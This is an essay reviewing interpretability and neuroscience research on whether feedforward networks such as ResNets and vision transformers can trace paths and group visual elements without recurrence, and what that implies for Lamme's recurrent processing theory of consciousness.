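In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) found a feedforward network that works one link at a time. They trained a six-layer transformer on 150,000 random trees, each with 16 nodes. It received a list of the links, the root and a goal, and had to write out the path from the root to the goal. It wrote one node at a time, but at a fork it had to work out within a single forward pass which branch led to the goal. It got 99.7% of the paths right on 15,000 new trees.

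The first layer brings together the two ends of each link. Each later layer can look up the parent of the node reached so far and copy it to the position where the network will write its next answer. The network thus climbs from the goal towards the root, one link per layer, for up to five links.

To check this, Brinkmann and colleagues swapped an attention head's output between two different trees that had the same node at the height the head was supposed to have reached. The network did almost as well as before on paths of up to five links, so that node was evidently the part of the head's output that mattered.

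The network needs a different method for longer paths because it runs out of layers. It climbs from several nodes at once, stores the resulting stretches of path at positions whose original contents it no longer needs, and joins them where they overlap. When Brinkmann and colleagues disrupted the stored stretches, performance was unaffected on paths of up to four links and barely changed on paths of five, but it got worse on longer ones. As a fallback for long paths, the network also favours branches that don't end immediately.

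This is strong evidence that a feedforward network can learn to follow a path layer by layer. But the network collects the path at one position, whereas a spreading label changes each dash in turn. A probe of only the nodes along the path could miss this kind of tracing.

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) reports a method closer to doubling. It also studied a six-layer transformer, which had to choose the next step towards a goal in a graph with one-way links. The training graphs included short and long searches equally often and made simple shortcuts useless. The researchers changed attention weights one at a time to find which ones affected the answer, then worked out what information each of these carried. They concluded that each node's position stores a set of nodes connected to it, and that each layer merges these sets, so the reach grows exponentially with depth.

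A network trained on searches of up to 12 steps also handled searches of 13 and 14 steps, but not longer ones. The task became harder for the transformers to learn as the graphs grew, and adding parameters did not solve the problem.

These two transformers had the same number of layers, but one mostly moved a link at a time and the other merged whole sets. So we can't tell which method a feedforward network uses just because it succeeds at tracing. ResNet-50 seems more likely to spread labels, at least in its early layers, because its windows are small. A vision transformer could use either method.

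Two studies, *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023) and *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024), found that transformers given mazes as text internally represent which squares connect. In the first study, a linear probe could read these connections from the early layers of the best networks. A network needs this information to trace a route, but its presence doesn't show how later layers find the route.

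### Layer-by-layer evidence from images

*VLMs Trace Without Tracking* probed the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B on images of paths marked with coloured dots. At each block of the image encoder, a linear probe was trained to predict the colour of the next dot along the path from the features of the patch containing the current dot. Another probe was trained to predict the colour of the current dot.

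| Nearby paths | Model's tracing accuracy | Probe for current dot | Probe for next dot, best block |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 57.0% |
| One | 98% | 100% | 48.4% |
| Two | 28% | 100% | 36.6% |

Nearby paths weakened the information about where the traced path went next but left the information about the current dot intact. Larger image encoders did little better. Attention favoured the correct next dot over a rival dot on a neighbouring path, but least strongly when that path ran parallel and repeated the same colours.

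These probes test only one step of the path, so they can't show a label spreading. Probes for dots two, three and four steps ahead could show it if the more distant dots became readable only at later blocks. The model also wasn't specially trained to trace paths, so a negative result would be little evidence about a network that had learned Pathfinder.

*The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* provides indirect evidence from networks that did learn to find routes through image mazes. The networks were ResNets with 8 to 44 layers. Deeper networks generally solved more mazes, and larger mazes were harder at any given depth. After eight layers, a single unit's view covers a whole small maze, but accuracy kept rising beyond 20 layers. Widening the view by spacing out the filters' inputs improved accuracy, and depth still helped. With the wider view, feedforward networks solved 75.6% of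 small mazes with 8 layers and 95.0% with 20.

So the extra layers did more than bring distant parts of the maze into view. They may have spread a label, joined stretches of route or filled in dead ends. Comparing separately trained networks can't distinguish these possibilities, and deeper networks also do better at many tasks that involve no tracing. Removing blocks one by one from a single trained network, to see whether it fails on the longest routes first, would be more informative.

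### Refinement in residual networks

Researchers have removed blocks from residual networks before, but mostly from networks trained to name objects. *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2016) discusses experiments by Veit and colleagues in which removing any layer from a 15-layer VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance, while removing one from a ResNet usually made little difference. Shuffling layers in a 110-layer ResNet also often caused only a small rise in errors, as long as each layer stayed among others of the same size.

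Greff and colleagues suggest that this happens because successive blocks improve the same features instead of computing new ones. The first block in a group of equal-sized blocks makes a rough estimate, and the others refine it. If a(k) is the estimate of a feature after block k and A is its final value, the error a(k) − A should average zero over many images, and its spread should shrink from block to block. They tested this with 5,000 photographs on a ResNet-50 trained to name objects. The average error was close to zero in the first three of the network's four groups, and the spread fell within each group.

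Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, approached refinement through the training loss, which measures how wrong the network's answer is. If a block adds a small correction F(h) to the representation h, then

L(h + F(h)) ≈ L(h) + F(h) · ∂L/∂h

The loss L falls when the last term is negative, so training pushes each block to move the representation in a direction that reduces the loss. In networks trained on small photographs, the blocks did move it that way, especially the later ones. The early blocks changed the representation much more, and in two of the four designs, performance collapsed when the first few were removed. Late blocks mainly corrected images the network was already close to getting right.

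This kind of refinement is consistent with label spreading, because a mark can only pass through many blocks if they represent it in compatible ways. But refinement gradually improves an estimate that is already roughly right, whereas label spreading should change a distant dash's features abruptly when the mark arrives, because they carry no information about the mark before then. If the mark moves one link per layer, only about one of the 150 dashes in a Pathfinder image changes this way in each layer, so measurements averaged over the whole image could easily miss it.

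Jastrzębski and colleagues attached the network's classifier after successive blocks to see after which block the network classified each image correctly. The same simple experiment could be run on Pathfinder. If a network spreads labels layer by layer, it should classify short paths correctly after fewer blocks than long ones.

### Reusing blocks in vision transformers

Label spreading repeats one operation, so a network that spreads labels might work with one block applied many times. Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, tested whether trained vision transformers can be rewritten this way. They measured how similar the features were from layer to layer and divided the layers into a few consecutive phases. For each phase, they then trained one block, run repeatedly, to reproduce the activity of every layer in that phase.

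When two such blocks replaced DINOv2's twelve, a linear classifier named objects with 81.2% accuracy, which is 96% of the original's 84.5%. Three blocks kept 98%. The loss was larger for labeling each part of a scene, a task closer to grouping. Two blocks kept 83% of the original score on that task, and three kept 91%.

Two details limit what the result shows about learned algorithms. Reused blocks reproduced the activity of untrained transformers even better than that of trained ones, so part of the similarity between layers comes from the architecture. Each reused block also received a signal telling it which layer it was replacing, so its steps were not strictly identical.

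Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition*, trained single-block transformers from scratch without such a signal. Running one block 12 times gave 77.9% accuracy on ImageNet, against 78.9% for a standard transformer with ten times as many parameters. In a narrower network, replacing the separate blocks with one repeated block reduced accuracy from 78.2% to 68.1%. The repeated block also behaved differently at different steps. Its attention picked out the main object best around the middle of the run, while its classification of the object kept improving afterwards.

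*One Block, Multiple Depths* (Bulat, Ouali and Tzimiropoulos, 2026) describes a model that repeats one block and matches a standard transformer, with 83.0% accuracy against 82.8%. The block mixes four sets of feedforward weights in proportions that change with depth, so the model reuses its attention weights but does not repeat exactly the same operation. In the paper's small model, using one set of feedforward weights throughout cut accuracy from 78.2% to 70.6%.

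None of this shows that vision transformers spread labels. These networks learned from photographs of objects, which they can often name without tracing anything. Even in a network trained on Pathfinder, reusable blocks would not distinguish label spreading from doubling or from erasing paths from their loose ends, because all three methods repeat a single operation. A network could also spread labels without having reusable blocks, since it could learn the same rule separately in each layer, with different weights and a different internal code for the mark.

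An experimenter could still use a single-block transformer to test the hypothesis by training it on Pathfinder and varying the number of steps it runs. Each extra step should extend its reach by about the same number of links if it spreads labels, but should double its reach if it uses doubling.

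## Is a deep feedforward network unrolled recurrence?

A transformer that runs one block twelve times is a recurrent network, but a computer can also run it as a stack of twelve identical blocks with no loop. Rewriting a recurrent network this way, with one copy of the layer for each step, is called unrolling. Some researchers also regard deep feedforward networks as unrolled recurrent networks. Whether they are right depends on the network and on what "recurrent" means.

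### Two units, three steps

Suppose a recurrent network has two units, A and B. At each step, A receives a constant input of 1 plus half of B's previous output, and B receives 0.8 times A's previous output:

a(t) = max(0, 1 + 0.5 × b(t−1))

b(t) = max(0, 0.8 × a(t−1))

Both units start at 0 and run for three steps.

| Step | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

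A's output rises at step 3 because its own output from step 1 has come back to it through B.

Unrolling the network gives three copies of each unit: A1 and B1 in the first layer, A2 and B2 in the second, and A3 and B3 in the third. The input connects to every copy of A. A1 connects to B2 and A2 to B3 with a weight of 0.8, and B1 connects to A2 and B2 to A3 with a weight of 0.5. One pass through the layers produces the same six numbers. The new network has six units instead of two and four connections between units instead of two. It has no loop, because A1 still affects A3 but they are now different units.

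The same procedure converts any recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps into an equivalent feedforward network.

### Why the converse fails

If the weight from A2 to B3 changes from 0.8 to 0.3, B3 outputs 0.3. The original pair of units can't reproduce this with any choice of its two weights, because A outputs 1 at both of the first two steps, so B must give the same output at steps 2 and 3. The feedforward network has four weights that can vary freely, and it matches the original units only if those weights form two equal pairs.

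Nothing in ordinary training encourages such matches. *Path-Normalized Optimization of Recurrent Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2016) describes both kinds of network using a rule that assigns a parameter to each connection. In an unrolled recurrent network, many connections share the same parameter, whereas in a standard feedforward network each connection has its own.

However, *Deep Equilibrium Models* (2019) proves that any deep network can be rewritten as one that uses the same weights at every layer, with no extra depth. The proof puts all the original layers side by side in one large layer. For a three-layer network, the large layer has three parts. The input feeds part 1, part 1 feeds part 2, and part 2 feeds part 3. After the large layer has run three times, part 3 holds the original network's output.

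The rewritten network reuses its weights, but its large layer has as many units as all the original layers together, and it contains no loop, since part 3 never sends anything back to part 1. Most feedforward networks are therefore not the unrolled form of any smaller recurrent network, so the converse fails in the sense that matters here.

In *Going in circles is the way forward*, Ruben van Bergen and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte treat feedforward networks as a special case of recurrent ones, because a recurrent network becomes feedforward when the weights of all its loops are set to zero. But unrolled recurrent networks are also a special case of feedforward ones, namely those that repeat the same weights across layers. Neither fact shows whether a trained ResNet works like a recurrent network.

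### Four meanings of "recurrent"

People who call a network recurrent may mean any of four things:

- Looping: a unit's output returns to that unit, directly or through other units.
- Weight reuse: the network applies the same weights at successive steps or layers. Reuse at different places in the image doesn't count, or every convolutional network would be recurrent.
- Repetition: successive layers compute approximately the same function, even if their weights differ.
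- Depth: the network has enough successive steps for the task.

| Network | Looping | Weight reuse | Repetition | Depth for 14-dash paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hGRU, eight rounds | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same hGRU, unrolled | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ResNet-152 | No | No | Possibly | Yes |
| U-Net | No | No | Not shown | Yes |
| Vision transformer, 12 layers | No | No | Partly, on photographs | Yes, in principle |

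Linsley and colleagues' hGRU is recurrent in every sense, although its rounds are not quite identical because each has its own learned scaling factor. Unrolling it removes the loop but changes no other entry in the table.

### ResNets

*Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex* (Liao and Poggio, 2016) makes the best-known case for treating ResNets as recurrent. If every block applies the same function, the stack is exactly a single recurrent layer, unrolled. The image enters once, and the layer then repeatedly updates its own state. In an ordinary ResNet, the function changes from block to block, so this equivalence does not hold.

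Liao and Poggio trained both kinds of network to classify small photographs and found that sharing weights across steps reduced accuracy only slightly. They still had to normalise activity separately at each step, because sharing the normalisation statistics generally made results worse. They suggested, as a "radical conjecture", that most deep feedforward networks work well because they approximate recurrent computations.

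Later experiments also found that weight sharing reduced accuracy only slightly, at least when done with some care. In *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth*, a ResNet-50 that shared weights between layers of matching shape classified ImageNet photographs with 75.13% accuracy, compared with 76.48% for an ordinary one. When Jastrzębski and colleagues shared most of the blocks in a 110-layer ResNet, it at first did worse than a 38-layer ResNet with about as many parameters. Normalising each step separately reduced its error to 6.62%, compared with 6.99% for the 38-layer network and 6.13% for the ordinary 110-layer network.

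These experiments show that a network forced to repeat the same function can do nearly as well as an ordinary ResNet. But the ordinary ResNet may still have learned a different function in each block.

In *Can neural networks benefit from objectives that encourage iterative convergent computations?*, Lippl, Peters and Kriegeskorte (2024) examined ordinary trained ResNets that had three groups of 16 blocks and classified small photographs. Removing any block except the network's first made little difference. Running the last block of a group up to 16 more times raised the error rate, so the network overshot its answer instead of converging on it.

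Neither result settles whether the blocks repeat a function. Lippl and colleagues see a sign of recurrence when removing an early block does no more harm than removing the last one. A network with many dispensable blocks would pass this test even if each block did something different. Overshooting doesn't rule out repetition, because a ResNet with identical weights in every block also overshot in a small example in the same paper. The hGRU, too, lost its path when it ran for 40 rounds.

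Jastrzębski and colleagues got a more favourable result by running the last block of their 110-layer ResNet 20 more times while scaling down its output. Accuracy on borderline images rose from 43% to 53%. However, the test set had only about 51 such images, so the gain is about five images.

### The U-Net as one round of feedback

A simplified two-level U-Net shows why Kim and colleagues equated the design with one step of top-down feedback. The encoder makes a detailed map, E1, and then a coarse map, E2. The decoder enlarges E2 and combines it with E1 to make a new detailed map, D1. If D1 is the same group of units as E1 at a later moment, the link from E2 to D1 is top-down feedback, and the link from E1 to D1 carries forward the units' earlier state.

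In the actual U-Net, though, D1 and E1 are separate units with separate weights, and D1 never sends its improved map back up to E2. The network therefore has no loop and only one round of feedback.

Kim and colleagues' own results also show that the equivalence is limited to the layout. Their TD-CNN failed on cABC when it ran only once, whereas the U-Net, which also goes up and down once, solved it. Much of the U-Net's success must come from something else, perhaps its much larger encoder.

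### Vision transformers

A standard vision transformer applies blocks of the same form but with different weights. The evidence that these blocks repeat a function is stronger than it is for ResNets, since Jacobs and colleagues replaced DINOv2's twelve blocks with two reused ones and kept 96% of its accuracy at naming objects. Reusing only one block loses more accuracy. When Bulat and colleagues trained a single block, reused without changes, to imitate DINOv2, it reached 79.4%, compared with DINOv2's 84.5%.

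Byra and colleagues found that wide networks lose almost no accuracy when they repeat a single block instead of stacking different ones. Their largest model ran one block 24 times and reached 80.5% on ImageNet, compared with 80.8% for a standard transformer with about 20 times as many parameters.

This is weaker evidence of repetition than it appears. *Deep Equilibrium Models* shows by construction that a wide enough layer can hold several functions and use them in turn. A trained block could do this to a lesser degree, and Byra and colleagues found signs of it. Around steps 8 and 9 of their 12-step model, the shared weights began to be used quite differently for the token that collects information for the final answer. Which parts of the block mattered depended on the input it received.

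### Can a task require recurrence?

*Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) calls it a myth that certain tasks require recurrence. Any recurrent network that solves a task in a finite number of steps has an equivalent feedforward network. No experiment can overturn this argument, because it depends only on what the two networks compute. The unfolding argument against recurrence-based theories of consciousness starts from the same equivalence.

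They also warn that one feedforward network's failure at a task doesn't prove that feedforward networks can't do it, and ResNet-50's mixed record on Pathfinder supports this warning.

Wichmann and Geirhos distinguish what a network computes from how the hardware implements it. They accept that recurrent networks have advantages in implementation because they need less memory in a computer or fewer neurons in a brain, use less energy and are more flexible. Bulat and colleagues' model illustrates the distinction. It mixes four sets of feedforward weights anew at each of its 12 steps, but its users can instead calculate the 12 mixtures in advance and store them as an ordinary stack of layers. The answers stay the same, but the feedforward weights take up three times as much space.

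A recurrent network run for a fixed number of steps is equivalent to a feedforward network. But a recurrent network that traces curves of any length needs more steps for longer curves, so no single unrolled network of finite depth covers every run. Limiting the size of the image removes this problem in principle. A solid curve in a 150-by-150-pixel image covers at most 22,500 pixels, so a network that moved a mark one pixel per layer would need fewer than 22,500 layers.

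Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte accept that a recurrent network can be unrolled into a feedforward one, but they point out that many unrolled networks would be too large to fit in a brain. An unrolled hGRU, for instance, would need a new set of connections for every round of recurrence.

A recurrent network can also adjust its depth to the image, as Spoerer and colleagues' network did, whereas an ordinary feedforward network always uses all its layers. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte's case is strongest for a changing scene. A recurrent network can combine each new view with its previous estimate for as long as the scene lasts, but an unrolled version would need another set of layers for every moment.

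Time matters for still images too. Liao and Poggio estimate that one step of their models would take 20 to 50 milliseconds in a brain. If each of ResNet-152's 50 blocks and each of the hGRU's eight rounds took that long, ResNet-152 would need 1 to 2.5 seconds to answer and the hGRU would need 0.16 to 0.4 seconds. People in Kim and colleagues' experiment had at most 1.3 seconds to see a Pathfinder image and respond.

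These are good reasons for a brain to use recurrence, but the argument about size applies mainly to feedforward networks that are exact unrolled copies of recurrent ones. A feedforward network could use a different, more compact method, so Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte go too far when they say that feedforward networks can't replace a recurrent solution that is too large to unroll. For example, ResNet-152 is not an unrolled hGRU, and a brain would need slightly fewer connections to implement it than to implement the hGRU.

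The two sides therefore disagree less than the word "myth" suggests. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte accept that a feedforward network might match or beat the recurrent ones on the tasks they review. Wichmann and Geirhos are right that no path-tracing task on images of a fixed size strictly requires recurrence, but as Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte point out, this doesn't explain how a brain with limited space and time does the task.

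### "Recurrence in disguise"

An unrolled hGRU, a ResNet with the same weights in every block, and a transformer that stacks copies of a single block are literally unrolled recurrence, because merging the copies gives back the recurrent network. The term also fairly describes the layout of a U-Net, but a U-Net has only one round of feedback, so it lacks the repeated updating that makes recurrence useful for tracing.

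The idea that an ordinary ResNet or vision transformer is unrolled recurrence is a hypothesis about what its layers have learned. There is some support for it in transformers trained on photographs, but nobody has tested it in the ResNets that solved Pathfinder.

If depth alone made a network an unrolled recurrence, the term would apply to every deep network, whatever its layers did, and would be uninformative. It would include a network that recognised short stretches of path in one layer, longer stretches in the next and whole paths in the last, even though no layer repeated another's work.

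Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte mention another kind of hidden recurrence. Real neurons would need connections with their neighbours to compete as the responses do in AlexNet's max-pooling. The same could be said of self-attention, whose weights also compete. But these connections are about how neurons might carry out a single layer, and they don't make one layer a repeat of another.

Lippl and colleagues suggest that Pathfinder and cABC may be better tests of iteration than naming objects, and their training method offers a way to find out. It updates each block partly according to its own error signal and partly according to the average for all the blocks in its group:

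update = (1 − λ) × own signal + λ × average signal

With λ = 0 the blocks learn separately, and with λ = 1 blocks that start out identical stay identical. On small photographs and overlapping digits, raising λ increased the error rate. If raising it helped a ResNet learn 14-dash Pathfinder from fewer images, that would be good evidence that tracing benefits from repetition. Researchers would still have to examine the computations of a ResNet trained with λ = 0 to find out whether it repeats a function without such encouragement.

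## What does recurrent processing theory claim about grouping?

Lamme's recurrent processing theory came out of recordings from monkeys, and artificial networks play little part in it. Three claims often get run together when people discuss it:

- The primate brain groups by recurrent processing.
- No feedforward system could group.
- Conscious seeing is recurrent processing, and grouping is its function or its sign.

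Lamme has long argued that the brain uses recurrence to group visual elements and that recurrence makes seeing conscious, though his emphasis has shifted. In his main statements of 2006, 2020 and 2025, he does not claim that grouping is impossible for every feedforward system.

### From the feedforward sweep to report

In *The distinct modes of vision offered by feedforward and recurrent processing* (2000), Lamme and Roelfsema looked at how soon neurons in different areas respond to a new image. Activity quickly reaches many visual areas in what they call the feedforward sweep. Horizontal and top-down connections then change what the neurons respond to.

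In *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness* (2006), Lamme writes that the feedforward sweep takes about 10 milliseconds at each level of the visual system, so information about the image reaches the whole brain in 100 to 150 milliseconds. Some neurons respond selectively to faces from their first spikes. Lamme holds that the sweep alone, however far it travels, does not make the person consciously see anything.

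His most recent account is in Mudrik, Boly and colleagues (2025), *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness*, where proponents of five theories each state their case. He describes four stages, which he first set out in 2010 and which differ in how far activity travels through the brain and whether it is recurrent.

| | Feedforward only | Recurrent |
|---|---|---|
| Within visual cortex | Extracts features such as colour and motion, up to about 100 ms; unconscious | Groups features and separates figure from background; conscious "seeing" |
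| Reaching frontal areas | Prepares actions, at about 200 ms; unconscious | Supports working memory and report; conscious "knowing" |

Lamme says that recurrence within visual cortex starts around the time the feedforward sweep reaches the frontal areas. Some of its effects appear sooner, since late signals in the primary visual cortex begin not long after 100 milliseconds.

The main dispute with rival theories is over the top right cell. Global workspace theory ties consciousness to broadcasting information across the brain, so under that theory a stimulus is conscious only in the bottom right cell. Lamme thinks a person can consciously see something without attending to it or being able to report it.

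Lamme (2020), in *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing*, also lists four stages, but these are degrees of visibility: completely invisible, invisible but guessed better than chance, visible but unattended, and visible and attended. Lamme asks which visual functions survive at each stage. Feature extraction and categorisation survive even under anaesthesia. Figure-ground separation fails when a stimulus is invisible but works when it is visible but unattended. He therefore argues that conscious seeing begins with perceptual organisation, which includes grouping.

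### Base and incremental grouping

Lamme does not classify all grouping as conscious. He accepts Roelfsema's 2006 distinction between "base groupings", which single neurons can code, and "incremental grouping", which the brain builds up step by step.

Roelfsema (2023), in *Solving the binding problem*, gives the example of a neuron that responds only to red vertical lines. When it fires, it immediately signals that the redness and the vertical orientation belong together. A neuron tuned to zebras groups their parts in the same way. But because many different pictures of zebras make it fire, its activity doesn't show which contours belong to the zebra in a picture of a zebra beside a giraffe. Roelfsema argues that the brain needs incremental grouping to identify those contours, which it does by spreading a label over them.

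Features can end up in the wrong combinations when there is too little time for this. In an experiment by Treisman and Schmidt, people briefly saw coloured letters between two digits and had to report the digits first. They sometimes combined the colour of one letter with the shape of another, reporting a brown T when the display had contained a blue T and a brown R.

In his 2020 paper, Lamme counts base groupings among the operations that the brain has "hardwired" through feedforward connections, none of which, he says, depend on consciousness. A feedforward network that groups some things is therefore consistent with his theory. The contour detection that AlexNet learned might be a large collection of base groupings. Path tracing is harder to explain this way because there are so many possible paths.

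But Lamme and Roelfsema disagree about attention. Roelfsema considers the raised firing rate that spreads along a curve to be the neural counterpart of attention spreading over an object. Lamme lists "incremental Gestalt grouping" among the functions of recurrence within visual cortex, and says these functions do not critically depend on attention. If Roelfsema is right, tracing a curve takes more than the kind of recurrence that Lamme considers sufficient for conscious seeing.

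Someone looking at a tangle of cables sees all of them before working out which plug belongs to which lamp. Seeing the cables consciously may require separating them from the floor, but it doesn't seem to require tracing them. Pathfinder is therefore a less direct test of Lamme's theory than figure-ground separation would be.

### Late signals in the primary visual cortex

Lamme has spent much of his career studying one display, a square made of short line segments on a background of segments tilted a different way. A neuron in the primary visual cortex first responds to the tilt of the segment in its small receptive field. Later, it responds more strongly if that segment belongs to the square than if an identical segment belongs to the background.

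The late difference is good evidence for recurrence because the neuron's own patch of the image is the same in both cases, so information about the rest of the square has to reach the neuron from neighbouring neurons or higher areas. The late signal in monkeys tracing a curve supports the same inference.

Anaesthesia removes the figure-ground signal but leaves the response to tilt. Backward masking, in which a second image quickly follows the first, has the same effect. By the time higher areas send signals back about the first image, the lower areas are already responding to the second. The mask should therefore disrupt recurrent processing while leaving the first image's feedforward sweep mostly intact.

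Fahrenfort and coworkers used masking with the Kanizsa triangle, an illusion in which three notched discs make people see a triangle that isn't there. As Lamme describes it, they could still decode the contrast of the discs from activity in visual cortex when a mask followed the image, but the mask disrupted the signal that distinguished discs arranged to produce the illusion from discs that were not. Distracting the viewers with an earlier target did not disrupt that signal.

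Magnetic pulses to the brain provide evidence that doesn't rely on a mask. A pulse over the early visual areas, at the back of the head, disrupts awareness of an image if it comes about 100 milliseconds after the image appears. An earlier pulse has the same effect over higher visual areas. Lamme infers from this that the early areas are needed again after the higher ones have responded, as top-down feedback would require.

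In 2006, Lamme himself pointed out a weakness in the evidence from masking. Recurrent activity always comes with longer firing in high-level neurons, and the longer face-selective neurons fire, the more visible a masked face is. A mask might therefore make an image invisible by cutting that firing short, whether or not the neurons send signals back to earlier visual areas. Lamme proposed using a magnetic pulse to block feedback to the primary visual cortex while recording from face-selective neurons, to test whether long firing alone is enough to make a face visible.

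Masking is still a standard tool for studying recurrence in people. But *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* notes that feedforward and recurrent activity overlap in place and time soon after the first sweep, which makes their effects hard to separate.

### Objects on complex backgrounds

Seijdel, Loke and colleagues tested whether recurrence matters more when an object is harder to separate from its surroundings (*On the Necessity of Recurrent Processing during Object Recognition*, 2021). They showed 60 people objects on backgrounds of increasing complexity, with and without a mask. The mask reduced recognition more as the backgrounds became more complex. EEG recordings of electrical activity from the scalp also differed between the backgrounds after the first feedforward activity. This fits their finding that object information was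 delayed on complex backgrounds.

The results suggest that one feedforward sweep is often enough for an isolated object, while a cluttered scene needs further processing. But the task, as in the group's ResNet study, was to recognise objects, not to mark out their parts. A complex background could also weaken the evidence for the object, so that people needed longer to gather enough of it and lost more when a mask interrupted them. A slower feedforward process might then give similar results.

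In an earlier paper, Seijdel and colleagues concluded that the brain probably uses recurrence in complex scenes instead of being an extremely deep feedforward network. They said the success of deep ResNets does not conflict with this conclusion or affect the physiological evidence for feedback.

Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte call the evidence for recurrent computation in the primate brain "unequivocal", but find it less obvious why the brain works this way. Grouping is a strong candidate explanation, because the figure-ground and curve-tracing signals depend on how the parts of the image go together.

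### Too few levels for a long chain

One possible reason is that the brain has too few levels to trace a long curve in a single sweep. At 10 milliseconds per level, a sweep of 100 to 150 milliseconds passes through 10 to 15 levels, and some of those prepare movements. Roelfsema's outline of the route to object recognition has only five areas, from the primary visual cortex to the front of the inferotemporal cortex. Each area contains several layers of cells and may perform more than one step, but there is little time for extra steps, because a neuron firing at 60 spikes per second produces on average only 0.6 spikes in 10 milliseconds.

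If each level passes a mark along one link of a curve, even 15 levels could barely trace the 13 links of a 14-dash Pathfinder path, with two levels left for finding the dashes, and they couldn't trace a path with 50 links. A recurrent circuit can reuse its connections, so it could take 100 steps in a second at 10 milliseconds a step, or 20 to 50 steps at Liao and Poggio's slower estimate.

This argument is strong against a chain that advances one link per level, but weaker against doubling or layers that cover several links at once. The monkeys' curve-tracing signal arrived later at points farther along the curve, which counts against the brain using those methods.

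Lamme gave time and distance a larger role in the section *Is it all about distance, or time?* of his 2015 essay, *The Crack of Dawn*. He suggested that whether a visual function needs consciousness may depend on how far signals have to travel in the brain, how many steps they go through and how long this takes, rather than on how complex the function seems. This would explain why the brain can unconsciously categorise a face but cannot unconsciously separate a simple textured square from its background. A face-selective neuron receives the information it needs in one sweep, whereas separating the square requires comparing distant segments and then sending a signal back to the neurons that represent them.

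He proposed that conscious representations depend on recurrent interactions extending processing over space and time, but left open how far it has to extend. In another section, *The function of conscious vision*, he described consciousness as a "last push" that resolves what the visual system could not otherwise deal with.

That is the closest he comes to saying that no feedforward system could do visual grouping. But he is discussing what a brain can do without consciousness, and a brain's limits on processing levels and time don't apply to a computer running a 152-layer ResNet. The general claim about feedforward systems comes more from vision modellers, such as Linsley and colleagues in their work on Pathfinder and Doerig and colleagues in theirs on uncrowding.

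### From a definition to a set of functions

In 2006, Lamme wrote, "We could even define consciousness as recurrent processing". He wanted neural evidence to count as much as what people report, because reports also depend on attention, memory and language. People who can't report a stimulus because of brain damage or divided attention might still have seen it.

One of Lamme's examples is an experiment in which people watched a stream of letters while textured squares occasionally appeared around it. Afterwards, half of them said they had not seen any squares, but their brain activity showed recurrent interactions between visual areas. By his definition, they had consciously seen the squares and then failed to remember or report them.

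Supèr, Spekreijse and Lamme reported a similar result in monkeys in *Two distinct modes of sensory processing observed in monkey primary visual cortex* (2001). Activity after 100 milliseconds was weaker when the animals missed a figure. But when the experimenters included more trials with no figure, which made the monkeys more cautious, the late activity sometimes appeared without a report. Lamme thinks the monkeys saw the figure but didn't report it. Someone who puts more trust in the reports would conclude that the late activity isn't enough for seeing. The recordings can't show which interpretation is right, which is one reason critics find it hard to test whether recurrence is sufficient for consciousness.

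Lamme ends the 2006 paper by saying that he is defending the approach and does not claim that his particular definition is ultimately correct. He discusses grouping only briefly, as something that the exchange between visual areas supports, and puts much more emphasis on learning. Recurrent activity keeps connected neurons firing together, which can strengthen their connections, and he concludes that "we need consciousness to learn".

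*Challenges for theories of consciousness* (2018) observes that many such theories seem to imply that all beings, or even lifeless objects, have experiences. Lamme considers whether these theories need a "missing ingredient" that would set a lower limit on which beings or devices are conscious. This is a pressing problem for any theory based on recurrence, because simple feedback loops are very common.

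In 2020, Lamme made perceptual organisation central to his theory. He excluded every visual function that works without consciousness and looked at what was left. He acknowledged that this method mostly yields correlations, which would make grouping a sign of conscious seeing. But he also suggested that perceptual organisation might be the "machine" that generates the conscious percept, a much bigger role than it had in 2006.

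The boundary Lamme found was not clear-cut. Some studies detected Kanizsa illusions when viewers were unaware of the image, but others did not. People with blindsight, who deny seeing anything in part of their visual field after damage to the primary visual cortex, reported the illusion even when one of the notched discs fell in the blind part. Lamme concluded that some combining of features happens before conscious seeing, but that organising a whole scene into figures and background does not.

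In his 2025 account, Lamme says a theory of conscious vision has to explain why people see one unified scene even though dozens of brain areas process different parts of it, and why they see more than the light reaching the eye strictly shows. He argues that recurrence within visual cortex explains both because it carries out grouping, figure-ground separation and perceptual inference. Learning was prominent in the theory in 2006, but the 2025 summary includes it only as a possible extra.

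The same summary classes the theory as a form of functionalism, the view that mental states depend on what a system does, not what it is made of. It adds that the functions to be explained "happen to be mediated by recurrent interactions in most brains". That is a much looser link to recurrence than the one in Lamme's 2006 definition. Yet he still treats the difference between feedforward and recurrent processing as the line between unconscious and conscious vision, and he does not say whether a system that had the functions without the recurrence would have conscious vision.

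## Does feedforward grouping count against recurrent processing theory?

In Lamme's recent accounts, grouping connects recurrence to conscious seeing: people see an organised scene, and recurrent activity in visual cortex organises it. A feedforward network that groups seems to break this connection. In steps, the objection runs:

1. According to RPT, visual grouping requires recurrent processing.
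2. ResNet-50 solves Pathfinder with 14-dash paths, and it has no recurrent connections.
3. A network that solves Pathfinder with 14-dash paths must be grouping the dashes.
4. Visual grouping therefore doesn't require recurrent processing.
5. RPT is therefore false.

Step 3 is open to doubt, because nobody has ruled out that ResNet-50 relies on a shortcut. But the argument doesn't need ResNet-50. The hGRU that traces 14-dash paths in eight rounds can be unrolled into a stack of eight layers with no loops, which does the same calculations and gives the same answers. If the hGRU groups the dashes, it is hard to see why the unrolled copy doesn't, so step 4 still holds.

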